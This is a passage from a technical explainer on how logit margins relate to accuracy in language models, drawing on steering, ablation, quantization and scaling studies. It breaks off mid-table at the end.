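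Each prompt had ten worked examples followed by a new word. In the correct prompts, every example had the right answer, while in the shuffled prompts the same answers were attached to the wrong words, so "dog" might come with "gato" and "cat" with "perro". The researchers averaged the outputs of influential attention heads (three in Qwen, one in Llama) over 45 correct prompts to make a steering vector, then added it at one layer while the model processed a shuffled prompt. They measured the margin as the log-probability of the right answer minus that of one fixed alternative.

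They compared steering with patching. In the reference condition, they copied the last token's activation from the correct prompt into the shuffled run, at the chosen layer and every later one. Since this includes the last layer, the logits for the next token are simply those of the correct prompt, so the reference gain is roughly the margin that correct examples add. They also tried copying the activation at the chosen layer only, and shrinking the steering vector to the natural size, which is the distance between the activations on the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. The table converts their normalised results into nats, averaged over 64 new prompts per model:

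| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Change in margin, Qwen | Change in margin, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Patch at the chosen layer and all later ones | 4.41 | 2.64 |
| Patch at the chosen layer only | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| Steering vector at natural size | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Steering vector at its usual size | 2.40 | 2.17 |

Copying in the model's own activation from the correct prompt at one layer and using a steering vector of natural size both had almost no effect. The usual steering vector worked well, but it was 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama, so it doesn't reproduce the model's normal state at that layer.

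The small vector's failure in Qwen is consistent with the margin rising in proportion to the vector's length. The usual vector adds 2.40 nats, so one 77 times shorter would add 0.03, which is what the researchers measured. In Llama, the same calculation predicts 0.08 nats, about twice the measured effect. Both measurements are too imprecise to establish proportionality, but they give no sign of a natural state that even a small vector could trigger.

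The failure of the one-layer patch is also not conclusive, because Shih and colleagues changed only the last token's activation. Later layers could still draw on the shuffled examples through attention, and the task may be represented at those earlier positions or built up over several layers. They also chose the task and layer in each model because steering worked well there, so the result shows how steering can succeed but doesn't measure how often it does.

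To test whether the vector's direction mattered or only its size, they tried four other directions at the same length, including a steering vector for a different task and a random direction. In Llama the largest gain from any of the four was 0.085 of the reference, compared with 0.824 for the proper vector. In Qwen the other task's vector gained 0.665, more than the proper vector's 0.544, and a random direction gained 0.175. The proper vector's gain in Qwen therefore doesn't show on its own that the vector encodes the past tense.

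In another test, the researchers added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the model had quickly converted the vector into its own task state, the effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases, the task-specific effect disappeared unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layer 18 or beyond. They also found that part of the effect is tied to particular answer labels, which a later section covers.

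Shih and colleagues trained a model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. They then edited the activation that stored one part of the current state, without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the edited state 80 per cent of the time in one version of the task and 91 per cent in another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. A higher margin for one answer can't establish that the model uses the stored state to work out the next one, because pushing the model towards that answer would also raise the margin.

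### How does the margin respond to steering strength?

The strength of steering is the number α by which the experimenter multiplies the vector v before adding it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out its effects in a simplified model with no layers after the steered one. They studied the probabilities of tokens, but the last-layer formula given earlier, with αv as the push, gives the margin over a fixed competitor:

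m(α) = m(0) + α(w_a − w_b)·v

This is a straight line with the same slope on every prompt. The paper proves that, as α increases, the probability of most tokens instead rises to a peak and then falls, while the probabilities of the few tokens that the vector favours most keep rising and eventually make up most of the total.

Suppose we steer a model towards joy, and the expected answer is "happy". The logits start at 2 for "happy", −2 for "ecstatic" and 1 for "sad", and we ignore all other tokens. Each unit of steering strength raises the logit of "happy" by 1 and that of "ecstatic" by 2, and leaves that of "sad" unchanged.

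| Strength α | Probability of "happy" | Margin over "sad" | Margin over the strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 7 | −2 |

"Happy" does best at a steering strength of 1.5 and is no longer the top answer beyond 4, but its margin over "sad" keeps growing as the strength increases. An experimenter who tunes the strength only on the margin over a fixed competitor could therefore set it much too high.

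In a real transformer, the margin eventually stops changing linearly with steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that because the model rescales its state before computing the logits, very strong steering makes the logits approach values that depend only on the steering vector, not on the prompt. The margin between any two tokens therefore levels off at the same value for every prompt. At that point, no single vector could make a model answer "Canberra" for Australia and "Paris" for France.

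Their experiments on eleven language models support this. As steering strength increased, the probabilities of words related to the steered concept mostly rose and then fell, and a few words dominated at high strength. The model's average loss on ordinary text was lowest without steering, rose with steering in either direction, and levelled off when steering was very strong. In the theory, the increase in loss is proportional to α² for small α. Doubling a small α therefore doubles the change in the margin but quadruples the increase in loss, so the first few steps of steering add the least loss for a given change in the margin.

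The best strength also varies between prompts. Even if the margin rises by 0.5 per unit of strength on every prompt, a prompt that starts at −1 needs a strength of more than 2 before the expected answer takes the lead, and one that starts at −4 needs more than 8. In a real network the slope varies too, because the later layers respond differently to different prompts. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found theoretically that the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt, and suggest adapting the strength to each one. They also mention that Tan and colleagues (2024) measured how the difference in logits between tokens associated positively and negatively with a behaviour changes with strength. Plotting this curve for individual prompts, rather than only their average, would show whether a given strength helps most prompts a little or a few prompts a lot.

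## Why can the margin move while accuracy stays the same?

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin. Margins of 0.1 and 10 count the same, so an intervention changes accuracy only if it moves some prompt's margin across zero.

Take ten invented prompts and an intervention that lowers every margin by 0.8, then apply it a second time:

| | Margins | Mean | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.0, 2.5, 2.0, 1.7, 1.2, 0.9, −0.4, −0.8, −1.5, −2.0 | 0.66 | 60% |
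| Lowered by 0.8 | 2.2, 1.7, 1.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −1.2, −1.6, −2.3, −2.8 | −0.14 | 60% |
| Lowered by 0.8 again | 1.4, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.4, −0.7, −2.0, −2.4, −3.1, −3.6 | −0.94 | 40% |

The two steps were the same size, but only the second changed any answers. The first step reduced the smallest positive margin from 0.9 to 0.1, and the second pushed that margin and its neighbour below zero. Accuracy alone does not show that the first step had any effect.

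### How many prompts are close to zero?

With many prompts, one can describe the margins by their density. Write ρ(u) for the share of prompts per nat of margin around the value u. If an intervention lowers every margin by s, the model loses exactly the prompts whose margins were between 0 and s, so

accuracy after = accuracy before − ∫ ρ(u) du, from u = 0 to u = s

A small uniform shift s in the margins changes accuracy by about s × ρ(0), where ρ(0) is the density of margins at zero, because the density hardly varies over a range that small.

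Suppose two models have margins that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 nats. The first has an average margin of 2 nats and an accuracy of 75 per cent, and the second has an average margin of 6 nats and an accuracy of 98 per cent. The density of prompts at a margin of zero is 10.6 per cent per nat for the first model and 1.8 per cent per nat for the second. Reducing every margin by 0.1 nats therefore lowers accuracy by about 1.1 points in the first model and 0.2 points in the second. On a test of 300 prompts, that is about three prompts for the first model and an average of half a prompt for the second, so the second model's accuracy will often stay the same.

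The approximation fails for larger shifts. Lowering the second model's margins by 3 nats reduces its accuracy by 13.6 points, compared with the 5.4 the formula predicts, because the shift brings a denser part of the distribution to zero. A series of equal steps can therefore leave a good model's accuracy almost unchanged at first and then reduce it quickly.

### When is a flip impossible?

Interventions rarely shift every margin equally, but one can still rule out a flip on a particular prompt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, give a simple condition. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits and D the largest change in any logit. The top answer can't change if

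g > 2D

In the worst case, the highest logit falls by D and a competing logit rises by D, so the gap between them shrinks by 2D. Zhang and colleagues experimented on image classifiers, but the argument holds for any set of logits.

The same reasoning limits changes in accuracy. The expected answer can gain or lose first place only if its margin starts within 2D of zero. Suppose an intervention on the ten unaltered prompts changes no logit by more than 0.4, so that no margin moves by more than 0.8. The six correct prompts all have margins above 0.8, so they stay correct. Of the wrong prompts, only the one at −0.4 can become correct, since the one at −0.8 can at best reach a tie. Accuracy will therefore be either 60 or 70 per cent.

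The condition can be much stricter than necessary. If an intervention raises every logit by 5, the probabilities don't change, but D is 5, so the condition guarantees nothing for gaps below 10. Replacing 2D with the largest logit change minus the smallest, counting decreases as negative, fixes this because a shift common to all logits cancels.

*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves a similar result for probabilities. To change the top token, an intervention has to move an amount of probability equal to at least half the gap between the top two tokens. In the invented example, Canberra has 0.50 and Sydney 0.30, so a flip requires moving at least 0.10, enough to bring both to 0.40. Felicio uses this result to derive an upper limit on the flip rate, but the compressed language models tested typically had only 16 per cent of the flips the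 limit allows. A worst-case limit like this can show that an answer will not change, but it is a poor estimate of the number of flips.

### Flattening single columns of weights

Shreyas and colleagues wanted to know which small parts of a medical language model its answers depend on, and they measured both margins and accuracy for the same interventions. They studied ten models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and AFM families, four general-purpose and six trained further on medicine.

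The researchers altered single columns of weights in the MLP layers. Each column belongs to one neuron and determines what that neuron adds to the model's internal state. They flattened a column rather than deleting it, giving every weight the column's average size while keeping its sign. A column of (3, −1, 2) would become (2, −2, 2). This preserves the total size of the weights but removes the differences in size between them. A column's score is the average fall in the margin when it is flattened, with the competitor chosen on the unaltered model and held fixed.

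The largest search space had 663,552 columns, too many to test one by one. Shreyas and colleagues therefore used gradients to shortlist 256 columns per layer, flattened those, and retested the promising ones on new questions from MedQA, a medical exam. They kept columns whose effect was more than two standard deviations above the average for random columns. This left 38 to 66 columns in each medical model, although they calculate that chance could account for up to 18 to 27 per cent of them, depending on the model.

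Most of these effects are too small to measure reliably through accuracy. In MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma, flattening one selected column lowered the MedQA margin by 0.034 on average, compared with 0.001 for a random column. If the density of margins at zero were 10 per cent of prompts per nat, a fall of 0.034 would lower accuracy by about 0.3 points, or one prompt in 300.

They also flattened the highest-ranked columns together, using 300 prompts:

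| Columns flattened | AlphaMed-7B: fall in margin | AlphaMed-7B: change in accuracy | MedGemma: fall in margin | MedGemma: change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | +0.33 points | 0.036 | −1.67 points |
| 8 | 1.402 | −1.33 points | 0.432 | −2.00 points |
| 32 | 2.697 | −8.00 points | 1.690 | −5.67 points |

In AlphaMed-7B, flattening one column cut the margin by 0.595, yet accuracy rose by 0.33 points, or one more correct answer out of 300 prompts. Flattening eight columns reduced the number of correct answers by four, and flattening 32 reduced it by 24. From eight columns to 32, the fall in the margin roughly doubled while the loss of accuracy grew sixfold. The invented bell curve behaves the same way when a large shift brings the margin to zero on more prompts.

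The paper also gives the last fall as 12.8 per cent of the original average margin, so that average must have been about 21. Losing 1.4 out of 21 leaves the margin far from zero on most prompts. In Meditron, another of the medical models, the average was only about 5, and a fall of 0.644 reduced accuracy by 6.67 points. Raw margins are therefore hard to compare between models. The six medical models look more alike when the fall is measured as a share of the original margin: each per cent lost lowered accuracy by between 0.51 and 0.75 points.

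In the table, accuracy covers all the prompts, but the margins cover only those that the unaltered model answered correctly. AlphaMed-7B gained a prompt that it had first got wrong, so that prompt's margin isn't in the average. (A later section covers how this filter affects the results.) Xu and colleagues point out that a margin with a fixed competitor can also be measured on wrongly answered prompts, where any gains in accuracy must come from.

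The opposite happened in MedGemma's first row, where the average margin fell by only 0.036 but the model got at least five prompts wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Either the margins on those prompts were already very close to zero, or they fell by more than the average and rises on other prompts offset them.

The columns came from MedQA, but Shreyas and colleagues also measured their effect on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research. In MedGemma and BioMed-L3, the two medical models trained only by imitating example answers, flattening a selected column raised the average PubMedQA margin by 0.018 and 0.026, respectively. This suggests that the columns had been lowering the margin of the right answer. Yet accuracy did not improve when the researchers replaced the outputs of all the selected neurons with their averages. It changed by −0.4 points in MedGemma and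 −3.3 in BioMed-L3. The researchers treat changes below one point as zero, so they count MedGemma's accuracy as unchanged and BioMed-L3's as worse.

The researchers offer two possible reasons why accuracy didn't rise with the margin. Averaging a neuron's output is a different intervention from flattening its weights, and the set they ablated also contained neurons that helped on PubMedQA. A third possible reason is that accuracy depends only on the margin's sign. They measured the rise in margin only on questions the model already answered correctly, where a larger margin can't improve accuracy. Accuracy could have risen only if the model corrected some of its wrong answers, and they didn't measure the margins on those questions.

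A fall in the margin may not predict a fall in accuracy either. In AlphaMed-8B, flattening the selected columns lowered the margin on PubMedQA and on MedMCQA, a third medical test. Ablating the neurons lowered accuracy by 28.4 points on MedQA, but changed it by only +0.8 and 0.0 points on the other two tests.

### Gains and losses that cancel

Accuracy can stay the same even if many margins cross zero. Suppose an intervention on the ten unaltered prompts lowers the margin of 0.9 to −0.1 and raises the margin of −0.4 to 0.6. The model loses one right answer and gains another, so accuracy is still 60 per cent. The mean margin is still 0.66, because one margin fell by 1.0 and the other rose by 1.0. Neither average shows that two of the ten answers changed.

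The mean margin and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. If the margin of 3.0 rises to 7.0 and the margin of 0.9 falls to −0.1, the mean margin rises to 0.96 while accuracy drops to 50 per cent.

To separate the gains from the losses, suppose that the changes are small and don't depend on how close a prompt is to zero. A correct prompt becomes wrong when its margin falls by more than its distance from zero, and a wrong one becomes correct when its margin rises by more than that distance. This gives

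losses ≈ ρ(0) × average fall

gains ≈ ρ(0) × average rise

Both averages are over all prompts, and a rise counts as a fall of zero and vice versa. Subtracting the losses from the gains gives the change in accuracy, and adding them gives the share of prompts that switch between right and wrong:

change in accuracy ≈ ρ(0) × average of Δm

share that switch ≈ ρ(0) × average of |Δm|

Suppose half the margins rise by 0.5 nats and half fall by 0.5 nats. The average change is zero, so accuracy stays the same. But at a density of 10.6 per cent of prompts per nat, about 5.3 per cent of prompts switch between right and wrong answers.

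Felicio derives a formula of the same kind for the top two tokens, whichever of them is correct, and tests it on compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of open language models. On five sets of text, the measured flip rate was typically between 0.93 and 1.09 times the predicted rate. A median of 50.4 per cent of near-tied tokens moved towards a flip, about as many as moved away from one.

Random noise can leave an average untouched and still damage the ranking. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, added noise to the log-probabilities of Llama-2 13B chat. They measured perplexity, which depends only on the average log-probability of the tokens in a text, and how often the text's next token was the model's top choice:

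| Standard deviation of the noise | Perplexity | Next token ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 61.3% |
| 1 | 5.70 | 58.2% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 42.5% |
| 5 | 5.70 | 21.5% |

The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens besides the correct one, and at almost every position the noise gives some of them a large boost. A competitor re-picked after the noise is added would often be one of these boosted tokens, so the average margin over it would fall. The average margin over a fixed competitor would stay about the same, because the noise on the correct token and on that competitor averages out over a long text.

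### Flips in compressed models

Model compression provides many examples of gains and losses that cancel. Companies compress models to make them cheaper to run, for instance by storing each weight with fewer bits (quantization) or setting some weights to zero (pruning). Developers often check a compressed model by comparing its accuracy with the original's.

Dutta and colleagues also counted the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. As *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) points out, the share of such answers is the sum of the losses and gains, while the change in accuracy is the difference between them. Given both figures, one can recover the losses and the gains. The last two columns do this for Llama-2 13B chat on MMLU, where the uncompressed model scored 53.5 per cent:

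| Quantization method | Change in accuracy | Answers that switched | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bitsandbytes, 8-bit | −0.10 points | 3.35% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −0.15 points | 6.36% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −0.14 points | 6.49% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | −1.31 points | 8.09% | 4.7% | 3.4% |

The first three versions differ in accuracy by less than 0.05 points, but the second and third switched almost twice as many answers as the first. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise each of these counts by 54 to 59 per cent. In the most striking case, Cohere's Command R+ scored 69.5 per cent on the GSM8K maths problems both before and after 8-bit quantization, yet 12.4 per cent of its answers had switched, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

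The gains nearly match the losses, even though a wrong answer can change to either of two other wrong answers as well as to the right one. Dutta and colleagues explain the balance by the gap in probability between the top two options. In Llama-2 70B chat, this gap averaged 0.76 when the model was right and 0.43 when it was wrong, so wrong answers were easier to change. One form of 4-bit quantization changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. From their figures, about half of the changed wrong answers became right, compared with the third expected if the model picked at random among the other options.

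The density of margins suggests a simpler reason why accuracy can stay the same. A small disturbance can flip only answers with margins near zero, and there are usually about as many margins just above zero as just below, whatever the model's overall accuracy. If the disturbance raises margins as often as it lowers them, about as many answers become right as become wrong. A large disturbance can also flip answers with margins further from zero. Most of these are right if the model is mostly accurate, so accuracy tends to fall. This fits the last row of the table, although a general fall in the margins could produce the same pattern.

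*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found a similar progression in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The original was 49.6 per cent accurate. At about 6 bits per weight, accuracy was 49.8 per cent, but 15.8 per cent of the answers differed from those of an 8-bit copy. At 4 bits, accuracy fell to 36.8 per cent and 50.6 per cent of the answers differed.

Some flips are not caused by the compression method. The 8-bit copy itself changed 5.0 per cent of the original's answers, partly because of rounding in the original's 16-bit arithmetic. Felicio found that 16-bit logits are spaced 0.0625 to 0.25 nats apart, which leaves the top two tokens exactly tied at a median of 1.16 per cent of positions. A tiny disturbance can break such a tie. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of small models that choose between options, therefore reruns the uncompressed model with other batch sizes and orderings to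 see how many answers change without compression. It also measures the margin from the option the uncompressed model chose, correct or not, so a change from one wrong answer to another turns the margin negative.

Whether flips matter depends on what the model is for. Dutta and colleagues argue that a compressed model should behave like the original, and they compared the two on written conversations scored out of ten by GPT-4. With 4-bit quantization, Llama-2 70B chat's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02, although its MMLU accuracy had dropped by only 0.8 points. But the 13B model's score rose from 6.52 to 6.81, even though more of its answers had switched. They attribute such rises to noise in GPT-4's scoring, which could also have affected the falls. They treat flips as a warning sign, because flips may or may not lead to visible damage. They accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark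 closely resembles the intended use.

A flip rate can't replace accuracy either, because it doesn't show whether the changes did any harm. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that changed the top token at nearly the same rate on GSM8K text. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Wanda, which also considers the size of the activations, raised it by 4.8 points. Each flip changes a single token in a worked solution, so some may only alter the wording while others ruin the calculation.

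## Does the margin show the effects of scale and training before accuracy does?

A margin can rise from −5 to −1 without changing the model's answer, so it could show that a model is improving while accuracy stays flat. Developers would like to use such an early sign to judge large models from small or partly trained ones, because training large models fully is expensive. The evidence is mixed. The margin can be smoother than accuracy, but in a large test with small models, a simpler score gave better forecasts.

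### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it just by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that these sudden jumps in ability can come from the choice of score. In their main test, they rescored arithmetic answers from OpenAI's GPT-3 models by how many tokens separated each answer from the correct one, instead of by whether the whole answer was right. The jumps then became steady improvement.

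If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 per cent.

Accuracy can also seem to jump when the margin rises steadily, because accuracy registers only changes of sign. Suppose that on a free-text task the average margin rises by 2 nats with every tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model), and that the margins follow a bell curve:

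| Compute | Average margin | Accuracy if the standard deviation is 1.5 | Accuracy if it is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | −6 | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 10× | −4 | 0.4% | 25% |
| 100× | −2 | 9% | 37% |
| 1,000× | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10,000× | 2 | 91% | 63% |

The average margin is the same whether the individual margins are close together or spread out. Accuracy jumps only when they are close together, because most of them then cross zero at about the same amount of compute.

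*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps in performance but not all. For instance, the results of models that differ only in their random seed can form two separate groups. The average margin over many such models could rise smoothly even if each model had switched abruptly.

Researchers also disagree about when prediction works. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) reports that Du and colleagues (2024) claim one can predict abilities only once a model's training loss has fallen below a threshold. Gadre and colleagues (2024) claim that single tasks can be hard to predict but that averages over dozens of tasks follow clearer trends. A smooth score doesn't settle whether one can predict when accuracy will rise.

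### Where does the link with compute break?

The 2024 paper follows the calculation from the log-probability of the correct answer to accuracy, one step at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of open models, with up to 13 billion parameters, and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how well a score correlated with training compute across the models in a family. These are the results for ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions:

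| Score | Questions with a rank correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
| Probability of the correct answer | about 90% |
| Its share of the listed options' combined probability | about 40% |
| Accuracy | lower still |

Turning a log-probability into a probability can't affect a rank correlation, because it leaves the order of the models unchanged. The correlation first drops when the next step divides the correct answer's probability by the total for all the listed options. It drops again when the score records only whether the correct answer came first. Replacing accuracy with the Brier score, a continuous measure based on squared errors, doesn't restore the correlation lost in the division. The same ordering of scores by correlation held in at least 82 per cent of the combinations of benchmark, model family and summary statistic tested.

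The division causes the problem because it brings in the wrong options. When the correct answer has less than half the probability, whether it ranks first depends on how the wrong options split the rest. In the real data, the probability of the wrong options varied by many orders of magnitude among cases with the same probability for the correct answer. Averaging over questions doesn't cancel this variation. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the effect on accuracy depends on whether either was close in probability to the correct answer.

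Their comparison doesn't include the margin, but one can estimate where it would rank. The log-odds of the correct answer among the options orders models the same way as the correct answer's share of the options' total probability. With four options, the log-odds is within ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of the margin. If margins differ between models by much more than that, the margin should correlate with compute about as well as the share does, and less well than the log-probability of the correct answer alone. The margin avoids the loss of correlation caused by scoring each answer only as right or wrong, but it still loses some because it depends on the probabilities of wrong options.

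That loss is hard to avoid, since accuracy depends on the wrong options too. A forecast of accuracy has to include them, and it has to treat them separately. In this invented example, someone has measured three models and extended each option's trend in a straight line to two larger ones:

| Compute | log p(correct) | log p(option A) | log p(option B) | Margin over A | Margin over the strongest |
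|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | −12 | −9 | −13 | −3 | −3 |
| 10× | −10 | −8 | −10.5 | −2 | −2 |
| 100× | −8 | −7 | −8 | −1 | −1 |
| 1,000× (forecast) | −6 | −6 | −5.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10,000× (forecast) | −4 | −5 | −3 | 1 | −1 |

The margin rises by 1 nat at each of the first two steps. Extending that trend predicts a correct answer at 10,000 times the compute. But option B's log-probability is rising faster than the correct answer's, and by then B is the most probable answer. The log-probability of the correct answer would be just as misleading, because it rises steadily throughout.

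Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of the correct and wrong options usually rose together as compute increased on several benchmarks, which gives some reason to hope that such forecasts are possible. They left open whether anyone can extrapolate the trend for each wrong option on each question accurately enough to make them.

### Choosing training data with small models

A developer choosing between two collections of training text can train a small model on each, then train the large model on the collection whose small model scores better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested several scores for making this choice. The researchers trained models on 25 collections, in 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of collections, they checked whether the one with the better small-model score also gave the 1-billion-parameter model higher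 accuracy. Ranking the collections by the accuracy of 150-million-parameter models was right about 80 per cent of the time, averaged over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

They then replaced the small models' accuracy with continuous scores and kept the large models' accuracy as the target. At most small sizes, the probability of the correct answer and the total probability of all the listed answers did at least as well as any other score. On five of the ten benchmarks, these two scores were better than the margin. On those five, the margin behaved much like accuracy, giving poor decisions at small sizes and catching up only as the small runs approached the target's compute. On the other five, all the scores did about equally well. Over the last tenfold increase in compute, the margin and accuracy tended to overtake the two simpler scores.

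The total probability works even though it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that it shows how much relevant text a model has seen, because the wrong answers are usually on topic too. The margin removes much of this information by subtracting a competitor. The subtraction helps measure whether a model can tell the options apart, but a very small model may not be able to do that yet.

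*DataDecide* measures the margin as a difference of probabilities, not of log-probabilities. The two have the same sign on any one question but can change differently. Suppose better training data doubles the probability of every option, so that the correct answer goes from 0.001 to 0.002 and its strongest competitor from 0.003 to 0.006. The log-probability margin stays at −1.10, but the probability margin falls from −0.002 to −0.004, which makes the better data look worse. An average of probability margins also depends mostly on the questions where the options are most probable. The result in *DataDecide* is therefore a reason to doubt that the log-probability margin shows the effects of scale and training before accuracy does, but not a direct test of it.

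Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, reused many of these models and proposed a way to choose between scores. They define a benchmark's signal as the difference between the best and worst models' scores, and its noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (copies saved during training). They divide both by the average score so that scores in different units can be compared. Decisions based on small models tended to be better when the ratio of signal to noise was higher. The method would need a small change for margins, because an average margin can be zero or negative. Dividing the range of the models' margins directly by the standard deviation over checkpoints avoids this problem.

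Their main continuous score was bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, in bits, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It ignores competitors entirely. The table shows how often models with 150 million parameters ranked a pair of collections in the same order as models with 1 billion did:

| Benchmark | With accuracy or exact match | With bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
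| HellaSwag | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC Challenge | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| MMLU | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 51.0% | 90.0% |

Bits per byte gave better decisions on 90 per cent of the benchmarks. However, Heineman and colleagues' formula uses the same score for the small and large models, so the last column appears to show how well bits per byte in small models predicts bits per byte in large ones, not how well it predicts accuracy. The maths results in *DataDecide* support this reading. Maths decisions stayed close to guessing with every score when the target was accuracy, and became more than 80 per cent correct only when the target also changed to the probability of the correct answer. A smooth score can be easy to forecast and still be of little use for predicting when a model will start solving problems.

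### The first stages of training

The most direct evidence about the log-probability margin comes from a competition to design science tests that give useful results early in training. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi organised it with partners and described it in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026). The organisers supplied models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, saved at many points during training. During the first 200 billion tokens, the smaller models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on ordinary MMLU questions with lettered options, so accuracy hardly distinguished them. Half of an entry's score depended on how smoothly and steadily its results rose over training, 40 per cent on how well it separated a model trained on scientific text from one trained on general web pages, and 10 per cent on whether it ranked models consistently.

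Noor, one of the winning teams, used m(x) under the name Confidence Margin. The team reports that accuracy was volatile at early checkpoints while the margin was much smoother, and that the margin showed the correct answer climbing towards first place before it got there, which is the early sign developers want. But the team had first removed every question on which a confidence-based score didn't rise over training. Noise alone would make the score rise on some questions, and a test made only of those questions would show a rising average even if the model had learned nothing. To rule this out, one could choose the questions using some models and measure the margin on others.

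Another winner, Morai, subtracted the average log-probability of the wrong answers instead of the highest. In preliminary experiments, the team found that the average gave a more stable signal than the maximum, which is plausible because averaging three noisy numbers reduces the noise. With this score alone, Morai got 0.72 out of 1 on MMLU. A third team, Shaikespear, reports 0.73 for plain accuracy on MMLU, so the continuous score seems to have brought no improvement. Morai's result rose to 0.80 only after the team kept just the half of the questions on which the correct answer's probability had risen most during training.

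Shaikespear also tested the log-probability of the correct answer per token, without comparing it to a competitor. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this measure scored 0.63 and accuracy scored 0.75. It did worse even on smoothness, with 0.82 against 0.93. The two studies of training data would suggest the opposite, but the competition measured something different. A score can rank training data well and still rise unevenly during a single training run. TII concludes that scores like the margin consistently beat accuracy at detecting gradual progress. The published numbers only weakly support this, because the questions were also selected in a way that favoured rising scores.

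### After accuracy reaches its ceiling

The margin is also useful late in training, when accuracy can't rise any further. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied saved checkpoints of Olmo 0724 7B, an open model. They wanted to separate the skill of answering with a letter from knowledge of the subject, so they made a test that required almost no knowledge. A prompt might state that corn is yellow, ask what colour corn is, and list four colours labelled A to D. After three worked examples, the model had to give the letter for yellow. The test had 105 questions, each asked with the right answer in each of the four positions.

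Accuracy rose from near 25 per cent to near 100 per cent between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. The researchers also measured the average gap between the logits of the chosen letter and the next-highest letter on correctly answered prompts, where this gap is the margin. The gap was still small at 100,000 and 200,000 steps. It was much larger at the final checkpoint, at about 652,000 steps, where the model gave nearly all the probability to the right letter. Accuracy barely changed over those last 550,000 steps. The averages can't show whether the margin had also been rising before accuracy jumped, because they include only correctly answered prompts, on which the margin is always positive.

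Training can keep widening the gap because its loss depends on the right letter's probability, not on its rank. For a single-token answer, the loss is −log p(a), which is at least ln(1 + e^−m). This lower limit is 0.69 at a margin of 0, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.02 at a margin of 4. The loss can therefore keep falling long after the answer is right, but each additional nat of margin reduces it by less. (Some of the growth may come from an increase in the size of all the logits, which a later section covers.)

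On harder tests, where the same model was less accurate, it had only small logit differences between the answer letters at the final checkpoint, even on questions it answered correctly.

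## When does a margin mislead?

The gap between Olmo's answer letters kept growing long after its accuracy had reached its ceiling. Some of that growth may have had nothing to do with the answers, because a margin also grows when all of a model's logits grow by the same factor.

### Multiplying the logits

Multiplying all of a model's logits by a positive constant k leaves every token's rank unchanged but multiplies a single-token margin by k, because the margin is a difference between two logits. In the Canberra example, doubling the logits would raise the margin from 0.51 to 1.02 and the odds from 5:3 to 25:9.

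Raw margins are hard to compare between models whose logits differ in scale. A margin of 4 in a model with large logits may reflect no stronger a preference than a margin of 2 in another. Dividing by the unaltered model's average margin helps in part. Suppose one model's logits are twice as large as another's, and an ablation lowers the first model's average margin from 6 to 5.4 and the second's from 3 to 2.7. Both have lost 10 per cent. However, a model's average margin also depends on how often it is right, so the division also removes a real difference between the models. The result becomes unreliable when the average is close to zero.

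The division doesn't help at all if the intervention itself changes the scale. An ablation that shrinks every logit by 10 per cent lowers the average margin by 10 per cent without changing any answer. To detect this, one can compare the margins before and after on individual prompts:

| Margin before | After multiplying all logits by 1.5 | After a push of 1 towards the right answer |
|---|---|---|
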